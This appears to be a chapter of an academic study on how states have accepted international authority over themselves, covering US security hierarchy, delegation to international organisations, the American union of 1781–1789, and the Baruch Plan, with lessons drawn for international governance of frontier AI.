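If weaker states trade sovereignty for protection, they should spend less on defending themselves. Lake tested this in his 2007 study with data on other countries' relations with the United States from 1950 to 2000. He measured American authority over a country's security by the number of US troops stationed there relative to its population, and by whether it had allies that the United States did not share, since such allies would give it another source of protection. He also built an economic measure from dependence on American trade and how closely a country tied its currency to another's. He then compared these measures with defence spending as a share of GDP.

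Lake's main finding was that states subordinate to the United States spent significantly less on defence. According to *Rules and Enforcement*, a set of university course notes that reruns the analysis, the result held for security ties but not for economic ones. The notes replace his linear regression with a model better suited to skewed spending data and find the same pattern.

The security index is scaled so that the highest score in 1995, Panama's, equals 1. A rough calculation from their estimates links a rise of 0.1 on the index to a fall of about 14 per cent in defence spending as a share of GDP, and a rise of a full point to a fall of about 77 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the full-point figure runs from roughly 38 to 91 per cent. According to the notes, countries with higher security scores also started fewer militarised disputes.

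These results fit Lake's bargain but do not establish that authority caused the lower spending. An ally may spend less because it expects the United States to defend it, without recognising any American right to command. Troop numbers cannot distinguish this expectation from acceptance of American authority, or either from fear. Lake also reports that the effects usually lose statistical significance once he controls for region. He attributes this to subordinate states clustering in the same regions, which makes the effects of subordination and region hard to separate, but something else about those regions could explain the lower spending.

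Evidence on alliances in general is also mixed. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, argue that only allies that receive signals of reassurance will cut their military spending. By the same reasoning, a country that gave up its own AI programme in return for access to American models would want evidence that this access would continue. An order like the one in June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models would make countries less willing to accept this bargain.

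### A leading state that binds itself

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines why weaker states would trust the leader. He studies the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A victorious state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. To gain their acceptance, it has to reassure them that it will neither exploit nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that it can do this by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power.

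The leader gains by making its advantages last. Suppose it could extract 10 a year from other states during a decade of dominance, but only 2 a year in the following decade, after they had caught up. If it instead exercised restraint under rules that everyone accepts, it would get 7 a year throughout. Domination would then yield 120 over the two decades and restraint 140. With restraint, the leader also spends less on coercion, because other states have less reason to resist.

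Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making such promises. Foreign governments can watch their debates, lobby their legislatures and see a change of policy coming. His best example is the settlement of 1945, in which the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions. Most of these outlasted the postwar devastation in which it had set them up.

Critics such as Randall Schweller have doubted that institutions restrain a strong state when restraint matters most. The United States abandoned the Bretton Woods rules in 1971 and invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new Security Council resolution authorising the invasion, and both decisions support the critics' view. Ikenberry can reply that both had harmful consequences for the United States, and that a limit can still influence a state that sometimes exceeds it. But if the limits only add harmful consequences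 to some decisions, weaker states are relying on the leader's judgement about which consequences are worth accepting.

His argument also depends on the leader expecting its advantage to fade. In the example, a state that expected to dominate for both decades could extract 200, more than the 140 it would get from restraint. A government therefore has little reason to bind itself if it expects AI to give it a permanent lead. It has a much better reason if it thinks rivals will copy its models within a year or two, and it should then offer a deal while it is still ahead.

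### Bodies that slip their members' control

States can avoid relying on a leader by giving powers to an organisation. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal give two main reasons for doing so, centralisation and independence. Centralisation means a standing body does collective work that each state would otherwise do separately. Independence means the body has some freedom from its members, which makes its actions more acceptable. For example, a government may admit an international inspector to a site where it would never admit a rival's officials, even if both would look at the same equipment.

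An independent organisation may act in ways that the states that gave it power do not want. Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney call this "agency slack" in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), and analyse it using the economic theory of principals and agents. The principals are the states that grant a power, and the agent is the organisation that uses it. The agent may do too little work or pursue its own policy. States can limit agency slack by writing narrow rules, demanding reports, choosing staff carefully, setting up a second body to check the first, or cutting the budget.

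An agent has more discretion when its principals disagree. Suppose three governments oversee an inspectorate and want it to make two, five and eight visits a year, respectively. If all three must agree to change its instructions, the inspectorate can settle on any number from two to eight, because any change would make at least one government worse off. At seven visits, the first two governments want fewer, but the third blocks them. Majority voting would let those two reduce the number to five. Pooling can thus help states control a body they have created, although each state gives up its veto.

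Too much control by member states also makes the body useless. In April 2002 the members of the chemical weapons organisation dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, after an American campaign against him. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under inspection. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful, but future directors had seen that a powerful member could organise their removal. If a powerful state could have the head of an AI inspectorate removed for an unwelcome report, the inspectorate would struggle to reassure that state's rivals.

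### How much authority states have granted

Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues assembled a dataset of 76 organisations that shows how often governments accept these risks. They read treaties, rules of procedure and other documents and recorded, for each year, who could take decisions on the admission and suspension of members, changes to the founding treaty, the budget, policy and the settlement of disputes.

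They scored delegation and pooling separately. An organisation scores higher on delegation if bodies that governments do not directly control, such as a secretariat or a court, can set the agenda or take decisions. It scores higher on pooling if governments decide by majority, if the result binds them, and if it takes effect without each parliament's approval.

The data are evidence against the view that states never give up authority by treaty. Their main limitation is that they record formal rules. A court may have the right to issue binding judgments but receive no cases, and a secretariat with few formal powers may win arguments because only it has the facts. The scores also do not show whether a hegemon pressed the members to join. Keohane warns about this when he discusses agreements made under pressure. A state that signs because it fears invasion or economic collapse has made a choice,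 but most people would not call it purely voluntary.

### Wendt's argument for a world state

Alexander Wendt expects a world state with much more authority than any organisation in the dataset. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that anarchy will eventually lead to such a state, which he defines as a common authority with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single world culture, and national governments could survive beneath it.

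Two pressures drive the process. Military technology makes war more destructive, which gives states a reason to seek security in larger arrangements. People and states also want recognition as equals with rights, an idea Wendt takes from the philosopher Hegel, and they will fight those who refuse it.

Wendt describes five stages from anarchy to a world state. States begin without recognising one another's rights. They then form a society whose members accept each other's sovereignty but may still go to war. In the third stage, they expect to settle disputes peacefully but have no common defence against a member that turns aggressive. The fourth is collective security, in which all defend any member under attack. Each of these arrangements is unstable because recognition depends on the goodwill of other states, which might withdraw it. Only the fifth stage, a world state, makes recognition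 enforceable. Wendt guessed that reaching it would take 100 to 200 years.

Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that inevitability conflicts with Wendt's earlier work. Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he thinks states' interests and identities arise from how they treat one another. Shannon argued that if people make the international system, they can also choose to keep it. Wendt replied that even if the outcome is fixed, people can still choose how and how quickly to reach it. This makes his claim compatible with human choice but harder to test, since any setback can count as a delay.

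The desire for recognition may also work against a world state. Many peoples have sought recognition through a state of their own, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Some states also seem content without a common ruler. Canada borders a much stronger country and has not asked for a world state to protect its standing, though Wendt could answer that Canada's security depends on American restraint.

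Wendt's account of military technology is more persuasive, because it identifies a danger that grows while states remain separate. But as with Deudney's argument, greater danger does not ensure that states will unite in time, and even on Wendt's estimate, unification would take far longer than the development of frontier AI.

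## The American states, 1781 to 1789: a union without a conqueror

Thirteen American states declared independence from Britain in 1776. Between 1781 and 1789, they replaced a weak league, which had left them nearly independent of one another, with a government that could tax and command their citizens. No state was strong enough to rule the rest, and their union is the main historical example of states setting up an authority over themselves without a dominant state imposing it.

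### A Congress that could ask but not tax

The states' first shared constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in March 1781. The National Archives' *Articles of Confederation (1777)* shows that each state kept its sovereignty and had one vote in Congress, whatever its population. Nine states had to agree before Congress could go to war, make a treaty or borrow money. The states had pooled some authority, because four of them could be outvoted on war and still have to accept the result. But changing the Articles required approval from Congress and all thirteen state legislatures.

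Congress could not tax anyone. Instead, it sent each state a requisition, a demand for that state's share of the money Congress needed, which the state was supposed to raise through its own taxes. Congress called one requisition of $3.78 million "obligatory on the States", according to a document in the digital archive Documenting the American South. But it had no penalty for a state that did not pay.

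Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, argues that this system gave the states no reason to contribute. Suppose each dollar spent on a common army was worth 20 cents to each of the 13 states. A dollar would then produce $2.60 in total benefit, but the state that paid it would get back only 20 cents, so each state would do better to leave the payment to the others.

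The states paid more than this reasoning predicts. Dougherty's *State Contributions and Private Interests* (2000) finds that they were more likely to fill their quotas when the army was nearby or when their own citizens held public debt that Congress would repay. In the example, if 85 cents of the dollar's benefit also went privately to the paying state's farmers and creditors, that state would get back $1.05 and would pay. Dougherty's *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) later tested the states' motives with data on troop requisitions. It finds, with one caveat, that the states behaved as if they were protecting their own interests rather than acting from a duty to the union.

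Between 1781 and 1787, Congress received $1.5 million of the $10 million it requested from the states, or 15 per cent, according to Mount Vernon, the museum at George Washington's estate. Some requisitions at first brought in a much smaller share. A Treasury table in Documenting the American South lists about $7.58 million of an $8 million requisition as still owed, so only about 5 per cent had arrived. The table understates what the states gave, because South Carolina and Georgia had supplied the southern army with provisions that the Treasury had not yet counted. The shortfalls continued in peacetime. According to Dougherty's *The History of State Compliance* (2000), the states were better able to raise money at the end of the war but less willing to hand it over.

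Sobel (1999) disputes that this was a poor record, arguing that the states collected an even smaller share of their own taxes and that the federal government also had a lower collection rate after 1789. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, replies that the relevant evidence is whether the states ended up with too few common goods, such as defence. Sobel's comparison shows that unpaid taxes were normal at the time. But Congress needed a certain amount of money, whatever the collection rate. By the end of 1791 the new government had raised about $4.4 million, nearly all of it from import duties, which was roughly three times what requisitions had brought in between 1781 and 1787.

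### One state could block reform

Congress tried to fix the problem within the rules. In February 1781 it asked the states for the power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports. Rhode Island refused, Virginia withdrew its approval, and the request failed in December 1782 (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, 2024). Meanwhile, a committee that included James Madison had proposed letting Congress use force against states that defaulted on their obligations, but Congress never adopted the proposal (Journal of the American Revolution, *Coercive Powers Amendment*, 2015).

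In April 1783 Congress asked for the import duty again, this time for at most 25 years and only to repay war debts. By 1786 the main obstacle was New York, which taxed goods passing through its port to New Jersey and Connecticut and would have lost that income to a federal duty. As the Tax Foundation describes, Congress also considered amendments in 1786 that would have let it charge states 10 per cent a year on overdue requisitions and collect taxes itself, but it never sent them to the states.

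By then some states were openly refusing to comply. Congress had requested $3 million in 1785, and according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787*, the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. Town meetings in New Hampshire refused to pay because they could not afford it.

In Massachusetts, heavy state taxes and private debts led farmers to close the courts by force from August 1786. Daniel Shays, a former army captain, led an attack on the federal arsenal at Springfield in January 1787. Congress had voted to raise troops, but the states sent hardly any money, so Massachusetts put down the rebellion with a militia financed by Boston merchants. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) finds that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but lacked an incentive to do so, even during an armed rising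 in one of the largest states.

Shays's Rebellion strengthened a reform movement that had already begun. In September 1786, delegates from five states had met at Annapolis to discuss trade and called for a wider convention the following year. *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2019) treats this as a call for a stronger national government.

### The bargain at Philadelphia

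Delegates from every state except Rhode Island met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. Congress had asked them to revise the Articles, but they designed a new government that could tax, regulate trade and raise an army.

Most importantly, the new government's laws would apply to individuals. The old Congress could not direct its laws at citizens, as the Center for the Study of Federalism notes, so it depended on state governments to carry out its decisions. Alexander Hamilton argued that the only real penalty for a disobedient state was war, whereas a court could punish a disobedient person. A customs officer can seize one smuggler's cargo without starting a conflict with the smuggler's state. An international AI authority would face a similar choice between ordering governments to restrain their firms and licensing the firms itself.

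The delegates nearly failed to agree on who would control this power. Virginia, the largest state, had about twelve times as many people as Delaware and wanted seats in both chambers of the legislature to depend on population. Smaller states wanted to keep one vote each. In July the convention decided, by five states to four, to allocate seats in the House of Representatives by population and give every state two votes in the Senate.

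The southern states also wanted enslaved people, who could not vote, to count towards their share of seats. The delegates agreed to count three-fifths of them, which gave southern states more power, and barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The states reached their agreement partly through terms that harmed enslaved people, who had no say in it.

Finally, the delegates bypassed the Articles, which still required all thirteen state legislatures to consent to any change. That rule had defeated every earlier reform. The Constitution would instead take effect once nine states had ratified it, and it would bind only those that had. Specially elected conventions would decide on ratification, so state legislatures would not vote directly on losing their own powers.

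State sovereignty was central to the debate that followed, as Legomsky (2025) recounts in *The Origins of American Federalism*. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, feared that a distant government would crush local self-rule. According to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776*, they also argued that the alliance of thirteen republics had already proved itself by defeating the British Empire. Their argument was strongest on defence and weakest on debt, since the alliance had won the war largely by printing and borrowing money that it could not repay.

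New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the Constitution in June 1788. Virginia then ratified by 89 votes to 79, and New York by 30 to 27. North Carolina waited until November 1789, after the new government had begun work. Unlike the first nine states, which could have stayed out without punishment, Rhode Island consented partly because of a threat. It joined in May 1790, soon after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

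The two constitutions give different answers to most of the questions that apply to every case.

| Question | Articles of Confederation | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | State governments | State governments and individuals |
| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Decide on war, treaties and loans if nine states agreed | Tax, regulate trade and raise an army |
| Could members refuse or leave? | They could ignore requisitions and veto amendments, but the union was "perpetual" | No single state could veto a law, and the text had no rule on leaving |
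| Who enforced its decisions? | The states themselves | Federal courts and officers, with state militias in an emergency |
| What did the strongest state do? | Virginia approved the first import duty, then withdrew its approval | Virginia proposed a stronger government, accepted equal votes in the Senate and narrowly ratified |

### Between anarchy and a unitary state

Deudney uses the early union as his model of an order whose members restrain one another without a common ruler. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he calls such an order a "negarchy" and argues that it protects people from despotism at home as well as attack from abroad.

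Deudney argues that the union from 1787 to 1861 was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor an ordinary state system, because the American states had too little autonomy. The states kept their own militias, and President Washington depended on about 13,000 militiamen to suppress a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania in 1794. Even in 1860 the regular army had only about 16,000 soldiers, in a country of 31 million people.

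A dispute in 1832 shows how this order worked. South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened force, Congress lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down. Each side could hurt the other if it refused to give way, so both had reason to compromise.

The union was arguably already a state in 1789, though a weak one, since federal law overrode state law from the beginning and many countries have had small armies. Deudney's category is still useful for designing an international body because it separates the authority to make binding rules from the possession of overwhelming force. An AI authority could have the right to order a halt while its members kept their own armies and courts. But a large enough group of members could fight the authority, as the southern states did in 1861.

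### Why the states agreed

Riker's and Parent's theories suggest that a foreign threat drove the states to unite, and the states faced several. Britain still held forts on American territory, and Spain closed the Mississippi River to American shipping in 1784, as *America under the Articles of Confederation* notes. But the danger was greatest during the war with Britain, when the states accepted only a league. They formed a stronger union several years after the peace. Parent's theory can partly explain the delay, because it requires a threat with no clear end, and the war was always likely to end.

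Foreign pressure also divided the states. In 1786 seven northern states voted to let the American negotiator suspend for a generation the claim to use the Mississippi, in return for trade with Spain. This infuriated the southern states, whose settlers needed the river. Georgia's war with the Creek people on its frontier is a better example of a threat that favoured union. The state ratified the Constitution unanimously.

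The states also had reason to fear one another. Cooter and Siegel's *Collective Action Federalism* says the framers especially wanted to protect the states from foreign attack and from commercial warfare against each other. Commercial conflict was already happening, as New York's duties showed, but predictions of a general war among the states came largely from people campaigning for the Constitution.

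The procedure for settling disputes between states under the Articles of Confederation also had some success. If two states could not agree on judges for a border dispute, Congress named three people from each state, and the two sides took turns striking out names until thirteen remained. Congress then drew seven to nine of these by lot, and any five of them could decide the case. In 1782 a court set up under the Articles awarded disputed land to Pennsylvania over Connecticut, and Connecticut's government accepted the decision. States will therefore sometimes obey a court that cannot force them to, at least when they find the loss tolerable.

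Debt and trade do more than border quarrels to explain the timing of the Constitution, because the Articles could survive such quarrels, but Congress could not continue for long without money to pay its creditors. Debt and trade also help to explain which states ratified early. New Jersey and Connecticut, which had paid New York's duties and ignored the requisition of 1785, both ratified by January 1788, New Jersey unanimously. New York had customs income to lose and came close to refusing. These states may have had other reasons, but their votes fit their financial interests.

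A shared identity cannot explain the timing, because Americans had a common language and similar laws throughout the 1780s, but it probably made the solution possible. Voters who thought of themselves only as Virginians or New Yorkers would have been less willing to let a majority drawn mostly from other states tax them. The best explanation is that financial failure made reform urgent, fear of war widened its aims, and a common identity made majority rule tolerable. We cannot tell from one union how much each of these mattered, so two others are worth comparing.

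### Switzerland in 1848 and Germany in 1871

Before 1848 Switzerland was a league of 22 cantons, each with one vote in a common assembly called the Diet. Seven Catholic cantons formed a defensive alliance in 1845, and the Diet ordered them to dissolve it. They refused, and the other cantons defeated them in a war in November 1847 that lasted less than a month and killed about 100 people. The winners then drafted a federal constitution with two chambers, partly on the American model. The Diet declared it in force in September 1848 for every canton, including those that had voted against it.

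A coalition of Swiss cantons imposed union on a minority, so the Swiss case is less voluntary than the American one, although no single canton conquered the rest. It shows that union does not require a common language, since the cantons spoke German, French, Italian and Romansh. But they had cooperated for centuries and were small neighbours of much larger powers.

Prussia united Germany. It defeated Austria in 1866, annexed several German states that had opposed it, and formed a federation with the rest of the north. The southern states joined during the war with France in 1870, and the German Empire began in January 1871 with the Prussian king as emperor. Prussia had about three-fifths of the population and enough votes in the federal council to block any constitutional change. Even so, it bargained with the states it had not annexed. Bavaria, for example, kept control of its own army in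 peacetime.

Prussia used both force and bargaining, but no American state could have used force as Prussia did. Even Virginia, with about a fifth of the American population, needed the consent of the other states. Two powers lead in frontier AI, and each is much stronger relative to most other countries than Virginia was relative to Delaware. Either might form a union like Germany's with its own allies, but neither could bring the other into it the way Prussia brought in Bavaria.

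### Advantages that rival great powers lack

The American states began with advantages that the United States and China lack. They had recently fought a war together under one commander, George Washington, who then presided over the Philadelphia convention and became the first president. Most of their leaders spoke the same language and had grown up under the same legal tradition. No member of the union was a great power with its own foreign alliances, so none had to fear that another member was about to gain lasting military supremacy.

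The nine-state rule also suited the American union better than it would suit a halt to AI training. A union that could tax imports in nine states would still have been useful to those nine, and the founders could begin without Rhode Island because it could not endanger the rest. A halt to AI training has to cover every country able to finish the dangerous model.

The states also had not settled whether a member could leave. An explicit ban on leaving might have deprived the Constitution of its narrow majorities in 1788, while an explicit right to leave would have made every state's promise to stay less credible. Eleven southern states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, chiefly to protect slavery. Although the union had formed without a conqueror, the federal government kept it together by conquering these states, in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869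 that a state could not leave on its own.

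## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an authority to own atomic energy

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, an advantage unlike any that one American state held over the others in 1787. It offered to give them up if other countries would let an international authority own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. The Soviet Union refused, so the authority was never created. The offer is still worth studying because great powers have rarely gone so far towards placing a decisive technology under a body above states.

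The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to study the problem. That same month, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, formed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of a federal power agency. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos and taught the others the science. The consultants set out their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

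### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants unanimously rejected the simplest scheme, a treaty in which states promised not to build atomic bombs and let inspectors check, although they had started from this idea. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, because a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors at a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what its owner intended to do with the product.

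Some of the objections were practical. The report cites an estimate that a single uranium diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and instruments. Able scientists would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

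The consultants gave more weight to rivalry. If states could run dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first. Inspectors could calm these fears only if governments trusted their findings.

Invented figures show how hard that would be. Suppose states run 100 lawful plants and one of them secretly diverts material. Inspectors catch a diversion 90 per cent of the time but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest plants. They would then expect about five false alarms. Any given alarm would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being right, and few governments would risk a war on that evidence.

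### A mine as a warning

The consultants proposed to outlaw national plants altogether. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every mine, refinery, separation plant and plutonium reactor, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, the mine itself would be a warning, which the report calls a "red light", and other states would not need to find out what the ore was for. In the example above, the number of lawful national plants would fall to zero, so any national plant that inspectors found would be a violation.

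This depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and on thorium being useful only in combination with it. Rich deposits occurred in relatively few places, and neither metal had much commercial use yet. The Authority could therefore control every route to a bomb by controlling these two metals.

States and firms would keep the safer work, including medical research, small reactors and some power stations. The Authority would license this work and lease the fuel for it. The Authority's own reactors would have to make that fuel and would generate electricity in the process, so by the report's estimate about half of any large atomic power industry would remain an international monopoly.

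The line between safe and dangerous work depended on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to the fuel to make it unusable in bombs but not in power stations. The report admitted that a capable state could reverse the process. It estimated that a state that seized the fuel from one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Critics doubted even this. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, had already called leading scientists together to assess the idea, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release issued 12 days after the report was published. Denaturing never worked as the consultants hoped, so the Authority would probably have had to take over much of the power industry as well.

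The consultants did not expect UN guards to stop a state from seizing the Authority's plants, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A state that seized those on its territory would know that its rivals could seize theirs. This partly answers Waltz's worry that states would fight to control any central authority, since no single country would hold them all. But the scheme therefore relied on its members being able to rearm quickly.

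The plan was weakest against a secret plant at a site the Authority had no right to enter. The consultants suggested the Authority could take its evidence to an international court, which might then ask the suspected state to admit inspectors. They did not explain what would happen if the state refused.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

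*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces Baruch's changes and draws lessons from the episode for governing later technologies such as AI. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. Security Council members would lose their veto on atomic matters. He also left more mining and refining to private firms, and the Authority would own or manage only what could threaten world security.

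Baruch reasoned that disarmament without enforcement would leave honest states exposed. A commentary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes his argument that a country needs "a guarantee of safety" before it gives up its "winning weapons". The earlier report had relied more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan.

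Critics said at the time that the fight over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, including by going to war, and no UN vote could stop them. He was probably right about enforcement, but the veto also determined whether a majority could lawfully declare a great power guilty, and the Soviet Union expected to be in the minority. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to give way.

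The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The two plans differ greatly on the five questions.

| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | States and, through licences, the firms inside them | States |
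| What could the authority do without fresh consent? | Own or manage dangerous plants, and license or inspect the rest | Very little: two committees would share information and monitor the ban under the Security Council |
| Could members refuse or leave? | A state could decline to join, but a member could not veto its own punishment | A state could decline to join, and permanent members of the Council kept the veto |
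| Who enforced its decisions? | The other members, by force if necessary | Each state, through its own laws |
| What did the strongest state do? | It proposed the plan and would keep its bombs until the last stage | It would have had to disarm first, and it rejected the plan |

On 30 December 1946 the Commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions effectively blocked the plan, because the authority would have been useless without the Soviet Union. Talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

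### The sequencing problem

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. This is the sequencing problem, in which two rivals have to give things up in turn and the one that moves first is exposed if the other does not follow.

The American schedule began with raw materials. The Authority would survey the world's uranium, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. It would take over production plants later and weapons last. Zaidi and Dafoe call this schedule a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process once it had learned what it wanted.

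Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 forum post on lessons for superintelligence, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". That is a little harsh, because a negotiated charter would have fixed the order of the steps, but the Soviet Union could not have made the United States carry out the last one.

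This imbalance was already present in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which made raw materials the Authority's first job and reassured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset.

The sizes of the risks can be put into a simple model, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the completed plan is worth 6 to the Soviet Union, compared with refusing it. If the Soviet Union opens its territory and the United States then stops, the Soviet Union loses 9, because American bombers know where to find its plants. Let p be the probability, in Soviet eyes, that the United States will finish the process. Going first makes sense only if:

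6p > 9(1 − p), so p > 0.6

Gromyko's order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs first, shifts the risk to the United States. Suppose the United States would gain 4 from the completed plan but lose 16 if it destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union then secretly built some. It should go first only if it believes the chance of Soviet good faith is above 0.8. In 1946 neither government trusted the other nearly that much.

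Rivals can reduce the problem by taking small steps in turn. If the first step exposes the Soviet Union to only a tenth of the loss, and a dishonest partner stops right after it, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. A more patient cheater would wait for a later step, but it would have to give something up at each step until then.

Atomic energy was hard to divide in this way because disclosures could not be reversed. Once surveyors had mapped Soviet uranium and found the plants near it, the Soviet Union could not hide them again. The United States faced a similar but smaller risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

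The Soviet fear of exposure was reasonable. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and a January 1946 war plan named 17 Soviet cities as targets. The planners' main difficulties were too few bombs (the United States had only about seven at the end of that year) and too little intelligence about where to drop them. An honest international survey would have supplied much of the missing intelligence.

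Building on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from this that any monitoring scheme must reveal enough to rule out a secret programme, but not so much that it helps an attacker. They find it hard to imagine a scheme in 1946 that could have met both conditions.

### Why the negotiations failed

Stalin's bomb programme is the strongest explanation for the Soviet rejection of the plan. Historians believe that after August 1945 he was fully committed to the programme and unlikely to accept any international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Later events may have coloured Gromyko's memory, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, which would have ruled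 out the American plan whatever the order of its stages.

Soviet espionage made agreement harder. News of a spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing control, though historians disagree about how much it changed government policy. Spying also weakened the American offer, because the Soviet Union had less reason to make concessions for knowledge it was already getting without them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed secrets from the wartime programme to Moscow, and the US government had itself published a semi-technical account of the project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies.

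American leaders were not very eager to give up their monopoly. They saw the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected the monopoly to last a long time. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which proved much closer to the truth. Secrecy rules stopped Bush and Conant from challenging Groves effectively. His confidence rested partly on an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, which few others in government knew about.

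Ikenberry's reasoning about fading leads implies that a government should have been willing to make large concessions for an agreement in 1946 if it believed Bush and Conant, but could wait if it believed Groves.

Wider distrust and the terms of the plan also made agreement less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union were in dispute over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey, and by the middle of 1946 Truman had largely lost interest in concessions. Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was even in June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study that Congress published while preparing for later arms talks, introduces the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at control. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Most of the evidence fits a view between these two, that Baruch would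 have welcomed a deal on his own terms but preferred no deal to a compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. If so, better terms would not have saved the plan, because Stalin would still have refused. A more flexible Stalin might not have saved it either, since the United States was unlikely to disarm early. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union content with second place. The Authority's design was never tested, so the failed negotiation doesn't show whether it would have worked.

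### How a radical plan became official policy

It is surprising that the United States made the offer at all. Zaidi and Dafoe identify four conditions that helped bring it about. The public and many leaders feared that another war would destroy whole cities. A catastrophic war had just discredited ordinary politics. Governments were already building new institutions, including the United Nations. The atomic scientists, who had great prestige, organised to campaign for international control.

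Officials also had less idealistic motives. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union, and he turned to cooperation after finding that it did not. He set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Others expected an offer to please voters and a Soviet refusal to put the blame on Moscow. People with these motives could sincerely support announcing the plan without being willing to make sacrifices for it.

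Public support for an international authority was similarly shallow. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later, 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council.

A frightening AI accident might likewise lead a government to propose an international authority within months. The events of 1946 suggest that outsiders should judge such a proposal by what the government would give up first, since a government can back a proposal without giving up much.

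Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against relying too heavily on the comparison. Private firms lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled atomic energy. AI was already in wide commercial use when they wrote, and its risks are less visible than the destruction of a city. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, it gains little from more, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability would stop being useful.

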